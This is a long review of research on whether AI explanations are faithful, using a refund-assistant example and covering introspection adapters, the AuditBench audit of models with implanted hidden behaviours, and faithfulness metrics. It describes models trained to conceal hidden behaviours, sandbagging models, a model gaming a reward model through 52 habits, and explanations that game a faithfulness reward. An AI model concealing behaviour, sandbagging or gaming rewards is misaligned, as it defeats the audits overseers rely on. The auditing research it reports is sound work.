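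The assistant could share the operator's assumption without knowing the operator's opinion, so these figures don't prove sycophancy. Blind questioning, in which the assistant has no access to the team's opinion, can separate the two explanations. If the 75% falls, sycophancy was part of the problem, and if it stays the same, a shared assumption is more likely. A colleague can create more of these cases by pairing a conspicuous edit that has no effect with a less visible one that does.

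### Whether agreement is worth pursuing

Agreement has some value apart from what it reveals about causes. People can challenge a decision only if they understand the reason for it, and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that explanations can help them contest automated decisions that affect them. A shared vocabulary is also useful because the team can correct the assistant with a short instruction if both use a term like "doubtful refund" in the same way.

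Comparing the two accounts can also reveal that the assistant has misread the team's intentions. Suppose the assistant says it refers more refunds because the new instruction means it should be stricter, and a test confirms that the instruction is the cause. The team may reply that it wanted more thorough checks, not more referrals. The stated reason is faithful, and the team now knows it has to rewrite the instruction.

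The case against pursuing agreement is that a system can achieve it by giving false reasons. A customer who disproves a reason that never influenced the decision gains nothing. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Rewarding agreement also penalises true reasons that look odd, such as the age of an applicant's car in a credit decision.

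The two aims can conflict even when nobody trains for agreement. Sun compared three kinds of highlights, and the kind that linked related phrases did best on most measures. But with those highlights, matching the words people chose traded off against covering the words the model's confidence depended on.

Agreement between the assistant and the operators is worth pursuing on what words mean and what the team wants, because the operators have authority on both. They don't have that authority on causes, so the team shouldn't reward the assistant for agreeing with them about what caused a change. The team should score intentions and causes separately and use tests to settle disputes about causes.

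### What to report

A report of the results should contain:

- **The full table of counts.** Readers can recalculate every measure from the eight rows, but they can't recover the 30 shared errors from a kappa.
- **All three comparisons.** Each needs raw agreement, a chance-corrected measure with its interval, and agreement on each answer separately. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and raw agreement together because the corrected measures are hard to interpret when one label dominates.
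- **The operators.** The report should say who they were, what they had seen, and how well they agreed with one another.
- **The questions.** These include the exact wording, whether the assistant could see the team's opinion, and how many times the team asked about each change.
- **The coding.** If a model judge sorted the reasons, readers need its version, its instructions and its agreement with people on each code.
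- **The choice of cases.** The report should say how the team selected the changes, how it treated missing and "don't know" answers, and how the assistant did where the operator and the test diverged.

Labels such as "moderate" or "substantial" agreement are best left out. Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs for these labels somewhat arbitrary. The vets' kappa of 0.18 is "slight" on one published scale and "poor" on two others.

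## Asking a model what training changed in it

The refund shop used a two-by-two test to attribute most of the fall in approvals to the supplier's update. It can't narrow down the cause much further. The shop can restore or delete an instruction, but no single part of the model's weights stands for "refer small refunds", so nobody can undo just that change.

The supplier can retrain the model without some of the data, but this is expensive, and the supplier must first suspect the right data. It also may not know what the model learned. OpenAI rewarded a playful style, and its model learned to mention goblins. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

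Several research groups have therefore tried asking the model itself. Suppose the supplier fine-tuned the refund model on transcripts from a bank's fraud team. A full account of the change would answer three questions:

- What changed? The assistant now refers most requests from new customers.
- Which training data changed it? A few hundred transcripts about newly opened accounts.
- Why does the model now act this way? It treats a new account as a sign of fraud.

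Most of the research is about what changed.

### Describing a policy learned from examples

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, ICLR 2025) is the starting point. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious behaviour, then asked the models about themselves in conversations that gave no clue to the training. The models could describe their new tendency fairly accurately, although the examples never stated it, which Betley and colleagues call *behavioural self-awareness*. Plunkett and colleagues point out that this may not involve looking inward, because the training that made a model take risks could also have made it call itself a risk-taker.

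"Risk-seeking" is a broad label, so Plunkett and colleagues asked for numbers. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always took the option with the higher total

Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

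where *w*ᵢ is the weight of attribute *i* and *v*ᵢ is the option's score on it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without ever showing them the weights. They then inferred the weights each model was using from 50 new choices per character, and asked the model to report its weights in separate conversations. These are the correlations:

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
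|---|---|---|
| Weights in use and intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights in use | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original model's reports and the fine-tuned model's weights in use | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported weights and weights in use, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports were nearly useless, so the fine-tuned models weren't relying on common sense about what people want in a flat. For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about preferences the models already had.

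A correlation of 0.54 is still a rough guide. If the weights were normally distributed, it would put two attributes in the right order about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation of 0.74 would raise that to about 77%.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) reviews work reporting that models not trained to describe their own behaviour do so less reliably when the behaviour appears only under narrow conditions. The self-prediction studies found that general questions also tend to draw flattering answers. Researchers have therefore begun to train models to report what they learned.

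### Introspection adapters

An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's output while leaving its original weights alone. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained one that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning taught it:

1. Make many copies of one model and fine-tune each to show a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling or playing down fire risks. The researchers made 682 copies in eight categories, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B.
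2. Write a first-person description of each behaviour.
3. Attach the same adapter to all the copies, and train it until each copy answers general questions about its habits with its own description. Only the adapter's weights change.
4. Try the adapter on copies held back from step 3. A language model scores the reports from 1 to 10, and further training teaches the adapter to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.
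5. Attach the finished adapter to a model it has never seen, and ask the same kind of question.

Step 3 minimises the average of

−log *p*(*y* | *x*; *M* + Δᵢ + *A*)

where *x* is the question, *y* the correct description, *M* the original model, Δᵢ the fine-tuning of copy *i* and *A* the adapter. The copies share *M* and *A* and get similar questions, so the adapter has to work out most of the description from Δᵢ.

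Making the copies is expensive, but the finished adapter works on any later fine-tune of the same original model. Using it requires access to the model's weights, so the refund shop's supplier could use it but the shop could not.

### The AuditBench results

The main test used *AuditBench*, a set of 56 Llama models with hidden behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) chose 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each one in two ways, with sample conversations that showed the behaviour or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways, which gave four models for each behaviour.

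An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions each model using an auditing tool, then submits ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. Another language model decides whether any of the guesses describes it. Shenoy and colleagues report a success rate of 59% with their adapter, averaged over 16 runs per model. The next-best tool reached 53%, and the best tool that reads or alters a model's internal activity reached 44%.

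The adapter's lead may be smaller than that. In Sheshadri and colleagues' own runs, the agent succeeded 58.0% of the time using a tool that needs no access to the weights, compared with 35.5% using ordinary conversation alone. With this tool, a second model writes many varied openings, and the model under test continues them as plain text.

Allowing ten guesses is generous, since an auditor with one right answer and nine wrong ones would still have to find out which was right. Shenoy and colleagues also report that the adapter gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. This measure is even more generous, because one lucky match among many answers is enough.

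The judge for these descriptions was lenient too. It was instructed to accept a report of the right general type even if the details were wrong. One AuditBench model withholds information when a user might harm animals. Under the judge's instructions, "I will consistently reference animal welfare across every possible subject matter" counts as a match, though it describes a different habit. "I have issues with response length" matches a model that writes too much, but it would also match one that writes too little.

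Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of correct descriptions doesn't measure how often the adapter produces false ones, which are common. When the adapter is attached to a model without any implanted behaviour, the model tends to report behaviours from the adapter's training set. They also tested the adapter on two models trained to *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform. Some form of sandbagging was reported in 33.0% of answers from those models, but also in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that don't sandbag. If a supplier thought there was a 10% chance that its model sandbagged, one such report should raise that estimate to only about 19%.

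### Other reporting adapters

The method grew out of Diff Interpretation Tuning, which *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) tested on simpler changes. The researchers made 4,760 copies of a model, each of which brought up a particular topic only when a message began with a secret code. They trained an adapter on 4,660 of the copies and tested whether it could name the topics of the other 100 without the codes. For the Qwen3-4B models, its answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.21 when the researchers asked the models without the adapter.

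This adapter didn't transfer to other kinds of change. It scored 1.25 on models that had learned a news story instead of a topic, while an adapter trained on news stories scored 4.22. Shenoy and colleagues think their own adapter generalises better mainly because they used a larger model, though they also trained on more varied behaviours and added the step that penalises invented reports.

Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to name the secret codes, and it got none of the 100 right for any of the five models. They suggest that naming a topic is easier because the model only has to produce a little of the behaviour. To name the code, it may have to work backwards from its own test for the code, like working out a password from the program that checks it. An adapter might therefore reveal that the refund assistant has become stricter, but not which requests it is strict about.

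Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model they audit, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They run the model on prompts from the data and on an equal number of neutral prompts, and record its internal activity just before it answers. The average difference is

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*h*(*P*ᵢ) − *h*(*N*ᵢ)]

where *P*ᵢ and *N*ᵢ are the fine-tuning and neutral prompts, *N* is the number of pairs and *h* is the activity. They then train the adapter to keep the model's activity close to *v* while it answers questions about itself. A counterweight makes the model describe the behaviour rather than perform it. Without that, a model that had learned to switch to French might answer in French instead of saying so.

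Kutsyk and Zieliński tested seven implanted behaviours and a control model with none. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers was right. Their adapter averaged 66%, compared with 39% for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter was erratic, scoring 100% on a model that inserts French phrases and 0% on one that switches to French entirely. Its score on the French phrases fell to 10% when Kutsyk and Zieliński instilled them with different fine-tuning settings.

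The new adapter named a wrong behaviour in 29% of all answers, and the older one did so in 59%. Kutsyk and Zieliński describe the new rate as roughly half the old one, but by independent raters' labels, the older adapter made only 1.3 to 1.7 times as many false reports as the new one. Even when either adapter named the right behaviour, it often made up the condition that triggered it. The new method also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

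### Side effects nobody planned

All these adapters learned from behaviours that researchers had chosen and implanted, so the researchers knew the correct answer in advance. Suppliers usually worry about side effects, where the correct answer isn't known in advance. To find it, Yoshida and colleagues put 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories to 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, and to the original models. The fine-tuned versions used adapters downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, many of them trained for purposes unrelated to safety.

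A language model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with the harmful request. If *e*(*M*, *c*) is model *M*'s average score in category *c*, the shift is

Δ*e* = *e*(fine-tuned model, *c*) − *e*(original model, *c*)

If the average for fraud requests rises from 1.6 to 2.3, a shift of +0.7, the reference answer is that the model became riskier on fraud. The researchers sorted the shifts into five labels, from "substantially safer" to "substantially riskier", and trained adapters to give the right label when asked how the model had changed. For a second task with longer answers, a language model compared the two sets of replies and wrote reference reports of 200 to 300 words.

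These reference answers contain measurement error. The political persuasion category has only 20 requests, so a small shift there could be noise, and an adapter that reported no change would then be marked wrong.

The study also introduced a *delta-aware* adapter. In each layer of the network, let *x* be the input, *h*₀ the output of the original weights and Δ*h* what the fine-tuning adds. *A* and *B* are small matrices that the training adjusts. Leaving out a normalising step, the layer's output is

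- Standard adapter: *h*₀ + Δ*h* + *BAx*
- Delta-aware adapter: *h*₀ + *B*[*A*₀*h*₀ ; *A*₁Δ*h*]

where the semicolon joins two lists of numbers end to end. The trained part of the standard adapter sees only *x*, which carries traces of the fine-tuning from earlier layers but doesn't separate them out. The delta-aware adapter receives the original output and the fine-tuning's contribution separately. When the researchers added the two together first, its score on one five-label test fell from 32.5 to 17.5. The design works only if the fine-tuning is stored as a separate add-on.

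The researchers trained on nine categories and held out four (financial harm, sexual content, copyright and political persuasion), along with some of the models. The table shows how often each method correctly answered "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier". The first column of scores comes from always giving the most common answer in the training data. The *probe* is a simple classifier that takes the fine-tuned model's internal activity as input.

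| Test | Commonest answer | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, Qwen | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| New models, Gemma | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| New categories, Qwen | 43.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| New categories, Gemma | 45.0% | 64.7% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| Both new, Qwen | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| Both new, Gemma | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

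When both the models and the categories were new, the delta-aware adapter beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer by 8 points for Qwen and 1 point for Gemma. The test set had only about 84 shifts to report (four for each of about 21 models, a tenth of the 213), so an 8-point difference in one family may come from a few cases.

Accuracy also overstates the performance of a method that favours the most common answer, so the researchers calculated macro-F1, which weights the three answers equally. In the last row of the table, the standard adapter had a macro-F1 of 36.7, against 26.3 for the delta-aware adapter. But in all three kinds of test, and for both model families, the delta-aware adapter was best at writing the longer reports, which a probe can't produce.

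### Explanations that keep up with the model

Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to describe itself can change its behaviour. Its descriptions may then be out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that the descriptions don't always go out of date. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?", using correct answers taken from the original model. A penalty discouraged changes in behaviour during training, but some happened anyway.

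Suppose the original refund assistant approves a request that says "I have been a customer since 2015" and refers the same request without that sentence. After training, it approves both. If it had memorised its training answers, it would still report that removing the sentence changes the decision, but if its explanations matched its new behaviour, it would report that the decision stays the same.

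When the old answer and the new behaviour conflicted, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. The explanations also reflected changes from other training that ran at the same time, such as conversations that made the model warmer and more sycophantic, even though nobody had updated the explanation data for those changes.

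For the explanations to track the model's current behaviour, the training answers have to keep agreeing with most of that behaviour. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. In a more direct test, the researchers rewrote the training answers at every step so that a fixed share were right. The explanations continued to track the model's behaviour when at least 70% of the answers were right, but failed to at 60% or below.

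The ICML 2026 abstract says that the effect occurs "only" under this condition, but Guo and colleagues' full paper includes some evidence against this. They also trained Qwen on answers that described a Llama model, which matched Qwen's own on just 53% of questions. Qwen's explanations still fitted its current behaviour best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. An experiment with different learning rates also produced evidence against the condition. The 70% threshold is therefore specific to one model and one kind of error. Each model also learned to explain only one type of influence, so it is unclear whether a supplier could train a model once to explain its behaviour in general.

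### From what changed to why

Knowing what changed in a model doesn't identify the data responsible. Of these studies, Goel and colleagues' comes closest to doing so. When asked "What news headline have you been trained on?", their adapter answered well for models trained on 100 versions of one story, which recovers the subject of the training data. To show that particular examples caused a behaviour, researchers would have to retrain the model without them and check whether the behaviour disappeared.

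The training data may not resemble the behaviour it produces. One of Kutsyk and Zieliński's models learned only to name a formerly German city, such as Danzig, when asked for a place linked to a number. It then began to bring up German nationalism and the Nazi era unprompted. A developer who read an accurate report of that habit would look for nationalist text in the training data, which contained none.

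A model's list of its habits can also leave out the aim behind them. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on a model with 52 habits that all served to get high scores from a reward model. The model disclosed 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but its answers never mentioned the aim of scoring well. A developer who corrected only those 16 habits would leave the other 36, and the aim behind all 52, in place. OpenAI's confession reports had a similar gap between conduct and motive.

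Plunkett et al. and Guo et al. come closer to explaining why, because they ask the model about a particular factor and check its answer against its decisions. But the researchers had to choose the factors in advance. And a correct report that the refund assistant gives great weight to an account's age doesn't explain how training produced that weight.

### The model's own knowledge or an outside detector

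A correct report could mean that the model already had knowledge of what it had learned and the adapter enabled it to report that knowledge. Or the adapter might recognise traces of fine-tuning even though the model had no such knowledge.

Shenoy and colleagues favour the first account, partly because very small adapters work. On Qwen3-14B, a minimal adapter on a single layer did 69% as well as the full one. This shows the information is easy to reach, but that could help a detector too. AuditBench offers better evidence, because many of its models disclosed their behaviour without any adapter until the researchers trained them not to.

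Other results look more like detection. On the sandbagging models, the adapter mostly claimed that the model would fail certain questions unless the user gave a password. That was the pattern in the adapter's own training set, but the sandbagging models did not behave that way. The adapter's performance on the French phrases also collapsed under different fine-tuning settings, which suggests that it responds to how a behaviour was instilled. Yoshida and colleagues' probe, which is not a self-report by the model, was often about as accurate as the adapters.

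*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must draw on privileged access, and the model must represent its own states as such, not merely be affected by them. Some well-known tests failed the first condition, because a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model. Reporting adapters largely meet that condition, because their input is a general question about habits, which can't reveal which behaviour a model learned.

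The second condition is harder to test. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. The rule would often be right without monitoring anything.

Guo and colleagues looked for a link between behaviour and explanation inside their models. They copied pieces of internal activity from one question to another and measured how much each copy shifted the model's answer and its explanation. The two shifts correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The explanation therefore seems to draw on the computation that produces the behaviour. The model could still be simulating itself, working out what it would answer and reporting the result, but such a report would be useful to an operator.

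*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the wider research, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison that scores a model's report against an observer who sees only the model's text, a probe of the same internal activity, and trials with a sham or random disturbance.

The distinction affects how far a supplier can trust a report about a new kind of change. A detector is likely to miss changes unlike its training examples. A model with access to its own tendencies might report a tendency that nobody had thought to implant, but it could also learn to conceal that tendency, as the AuditBench models did with theirs.

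## Choosing a measure and checking that it works

Two accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations differently. An operator therefore has to pick a measure that fits the question, then test it on cases where the true cause is known.

### Three measures that disagree

Suppose a customer wants to return some shoes, says it is their first order and adds that they have lost the receipt. The assistant refers the request to staff. The shop then deletes these facts in different combinations and counts how often the assistant still refers it. These figures are invented:

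| Facts left in the request | Referred |
|---|---|
| Shoes, first order, lost receipt | 90% |
| Shoes, first order | 80% |
| Shoes, lost receipt | 65% |
| First order, lost receipt | 85% |
| Shoes | 60% |
| First order | 10% |
| Lost receipt | 5% |

One explanation blames the shoes and another blames the first order. Write *s*(*x*) for the referral rate on the full request and *R* for the facts that an explanation names. Two common measures are:

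- Sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(only *R* kept)
- Comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* deleted)

Sufficiency is the drop in the referral rate when only the named facts remain, so a low score is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the named facts are removed, so a high score is good.

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 90 − 60 = 30 | 90 − 85 = 5 |
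| First order | 90 − 10 = 80 | 90 − 65 = 25 |

The shoes rank first on sufficiency because they produce most of the referrals by themselves, but not on comprehensiveness, because a first order with a lost receipt produces nearly as many referrals without them.

*Infidelity* applies to explanations that give each fact a number. It is the average of

(predicted fall − actual fall)²

over a chosen set of edits, and a low score is good. Suppose explanation A gives the shoes 5 points, the first order 25 and the lost receipt 10, while explanation B gives them 30, 20 and 10. If the shop deletes one fact at a time, the actual falls are 5, 25 and 10. A scores a perfect 0 and B scores about 217. If the shop deletes two facts at a time, A scores 2,425 and B only 942. The measure is the same, but the choice of edits reverses the ranking.

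Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three measures can conflict. They construct a model with four input features and three explanations of one decision, and each measure ranks a different explanation first. Because the example is artificial, it does not show how often such conflicts occur in practice.

### The choices inside a measure

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures in a common form to find where they differ. Each measure specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness each use a single comparison, but sufficiency gives a better score when the referral rate stays high, and comprehensiveness when it falls. Infidelity measures how accurately the explanation predicts the effects of edits, averaged over many edits. Faithfulness correlation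 checks whether larger predicted effects go with larger actual ones, so it ignores errors of scale.

They argue that the conflicts arise because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only about a specific claim, and "because of the shoes" could mean either that the shoes were enough for a referral or that the assistant would not have referred the request without them. In the example, the first claim is closer to the truth. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference, so the operator has to decide which claim the explanation is making.

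The argument is persuasive for measures that compare a model's outputs on original and altered inputs. But the common form includes only such measures, which guarantees some of the agreement that the researchers find underneath the conflicts. Someone who thinks an explanation must describe the model's internal computation, such as the parallel paths Claude 3.5 Haiku used for addition, has a different standard of accuracy. The researchers accept that such standards could exist and limit their conclusion to highlighted inputs and importance scores.

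### Credit-denial notices

The setting can determine some of these choices. Shanklin and colleagues test this on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. They choose the reasons using a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. The procedure compares the applicant's risk score with that of an approved reference applicant and uses Shapley values to divide the difference among factors such as credit history. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

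The lender first has to choose the reference applicant. Suppose someone uses 60% of their credit limit, applicants who barely qualify use 55%, and the strongest applicants use 5%. This person's card use looks like a serious problem compared with the strongest applicants, but hardly matters compared with those who barely qualify.

Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the cut-off, because a notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and show where the application fell short. They also cite the official commentary, which suggests comparing applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. But the commentary's other suggestion is to use the average of *all* applicants, so it gives the near-cut-off reference only limited support, and the argument from the purpose of the notice is stronger. The bank's procedure allows a near-cut-off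 reference, although its published illustration uses a stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

Deciding how to treat factors that act together is harder. In the researchers' example, a short credit history and high card use add 4 points to the risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk score if only this factor improves |
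|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and recent enquiries, but correcting the card use alone would help this applicant more than correcting either one. If the card-use figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

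Ranking factors by the last column would work in this example but fail in others. If a lender adds a penalty when *either* of two faults is present, and an applicant has both, correcting one fault changes nothing, so the notice would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports a reference near the cut-off but does not supply a rule for joint effects. They leave the choice of favourable response and the method of combining results for later work.

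### Testing a measure on known causes

A measure that fits the question can still work badly. To test a measure, researchers need explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create such explanations by editing the information stored in a model.

In one of their examples, the question is whether Rihanna is a singer. The researchers make one copy of a model treat her as a researcher and another copy treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. The researchers give both explanations to the measure under test, along with the first copy, and see which gets the higher score. *Causal diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation wins:

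*D* = (number of pairs with *F*(faithful) > *F*(unfaithful)) / (number of pairs)

where *F* is the score. For a measure that never gives ties, guessing would produce 0.5.

The researchers used four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and reasoning in several steps. In the main experiments they put the false fact in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves, so that each explanation would state the edited reason. They tested several measures of reasoning text:

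- **Early answering** cuts the reasoning short.
- **Filler tokens** replaces it with dots.
- **Adding mistakes** inserts an error and lets the model continue.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the beginning and lets the model continue.
- **CC-SHAP** compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation.

The first three treat a drop in the probability of the original answer as a sign of faithfulness. Paraphrasing treats it as a sign of the opposite, since rewording should not matter. A preliminary version of the paper gives results for two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on all four tasks. The table summarises the eight scores for each measure:

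| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Filler tokens | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Early answering | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

No measure did well for every model and task. On fact checking, filler tokens were mostly right about Qwen (a score of 0.82) but mostly wrong about Gemma (0.28). The preliminary version called paraphrasing the most reliable measure because it beat guessing by a significant margin in five of the eight tests, but the version published in November 2025 reports that filler tokens performed best overall. A high ranking is therefore a poor reason to adopt a measure for a different model or task.

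The inserted-word test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced, scored zero throughout for a simpler reason. A prewritten explanation will almost never contain a word that the test later inserts at random, so the test gives both explanations the same verdict, which the formula counts as a failure. The zeros show that the test does not suit this benchmark, but they do not show that it fails on explanations a model writes for itself.

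Ties also explain why graded measures did much better than yes-or-no ones. With Qwen on fact checking, the filler-tokens measure scored 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.82 when it recorded how far the answer's probability moved. The published version adds that graded measures can be sensitive to noise and to the choice of model.

The method also depends on the edit working. The researchers tested whether the supposedly faithful explanation was less surprising to each edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was for fact checking, but less than half the time for analogies. The highest score in the table, CC-SHAP's 0.94, comes from the analogy task, so it may reflect agreement with incorrect labels.

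The refund shop could run its own version of this test. It would tell one copy of the assistant to refer all first orders and another to refer all shoes, confirm that each copy follows its rule, and then give both copies requests for shoes from first-time customers. Both should refer these requests, but for different reasons, which the shop knows because it set the rules. If a measure picked the right explanation in 60 of 100 independent pairs, its true success rate would probably be between 50% and 70%, so the shop would want to test more pairs before relying on it.

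### A measure that pointed the wrong way

A measure can also distinguish two models clearly but rank them in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on hard science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four judge models decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen acknowledged it 89.4% of the time and the DeepSeek model 54.3%, so the researchers took Qwen to be more faithful.

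They then tested measures that never look for an acknowledgement. One compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to its reasoning:

*D*(*p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *P*))

Here *P* is the prompt, *C* the reasoning text and *A* the answer, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier for edited concepts. If a faithful model needs its reasoning, removing it should change the answer more than it would for a less faithful model. The difference between the models was statistically significant, but the change was *smaller* for Qwen.

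Two other kinds of measure produced the expected order. One measures how uncertain a separate model remains about the answer after reading only the reasoning. The other uses gradients to compare how much of the answer's sensitivity to small changes in the text comes from the prompt and how much comes from the reasoning.

With only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time, so these successes are modest evidence. The failure is also disputable, because the judges looked for acknowledgement while the removal measure tests dependence. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can influence a model through reasoning that never mentions it. The DeepSeek model may have depended more on its reasoning while disclosing less. Even so, an operator who used the removal measure to find the model that disclosed more would have chosen the wrong one.

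Removing reasoning also gives a model an unusual kind of input, and the answer may change for that reason alone. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) warns against basing conclusions on such inputs. It proposes testing whether the answer and the explanation have the same causes by using activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run to another. This requires access to the model's internals, which the shop does not have.

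### When the measure becomes the target

A developer who trusts a measure may want to train a model to score well on it. Cheah and colleagues did this in July 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They added either a random word or a sentence such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" to each question, then rewarded the explanation according to a simple rule:

- Reward 1 if the addition changed the answer and the explanation mentions it, or if it did neither.
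- Reward 0 otherwise.

For each question, the model wrote 16 explanations, and training reinforced those that earned more reward than the group's average. The researchers chose questions so that half the additions had an influence, so a model that always or never mentioned the addition would earn the reward only half the time.

The measure was the Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention. The table shows models trained and tested on the same kind of addition. The last two columns come from question sets not used in training.

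| Addition | Model | Before | After | Held-out tasks, before | Held-out tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Random word | Qwen | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Opinion | Llama | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Opinion | Qwen | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The gains are large on familiar tasks, but on the held-out tasks only Qwen with opinions kept its full gain, and the models trained on random words scored close to zero. The opinions came from a fixed list of templates, so the score of 0.691 shows transfer to new questions but not to new ways of influencing the model.

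Training on one kind of addition did little to improve disclosure of the other. The best result was for Llama, which rose from 0.048 to 0.178. According to the paper's text, this model was trained on random words and was disclosing opinions, which the researchers took as a hint that it had learned a general rule. But their results table lists that score for training on opinions and disclosing random words. For the direction described in the text, the table shows a rise from 0.038 to 0.057, which is no clear improvement.

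The researchers checked whether the model was gaming the reward by writing shorter explanations or by copying from the question. Explanations did become shorter, especially when they left out the addition, which lowers the risk of a wrong mention. Copying did not increase significantly when the model correctly mentioned the addition.

Neither check would catch an explanation that contains the right word but makes no sense. One question asked what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. After the researchers inserted "tutorially" into another option, Llama switched its answer to making sure the directions were accurate. The trained model's explanation was that Remy would continue "without worrying about making sure they are accurate" or organised in a "tutorially" fashion. This contradicts the model's own answer and doesn't identify the word as the cause of the switch,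 but it earned the full reward.

Before training, the researchers recorded which additions influenced each model. They did not update those records, so if training changed a decision, the reward still depended on the old one. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from decisions shifting towards the old records, but they did not measure this shift.

When the researchers instead trained models to report, yes or no, whether an addition had changed their decision, the models became much better at detecting influence on familiar tasks, but their ordinary explanations still didn't mention it. Developers who want explanations to disclose such influence apparently have to train models to do that.

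### Whether gains carry over

In May 2026, Sun, Wang and colleagues studied whether training a model to score higher on one faithfulness measure also raises its scores on others (*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*). They sampled several reasoning texts for each question and scored them on one measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring text or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. The study covered three small models and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

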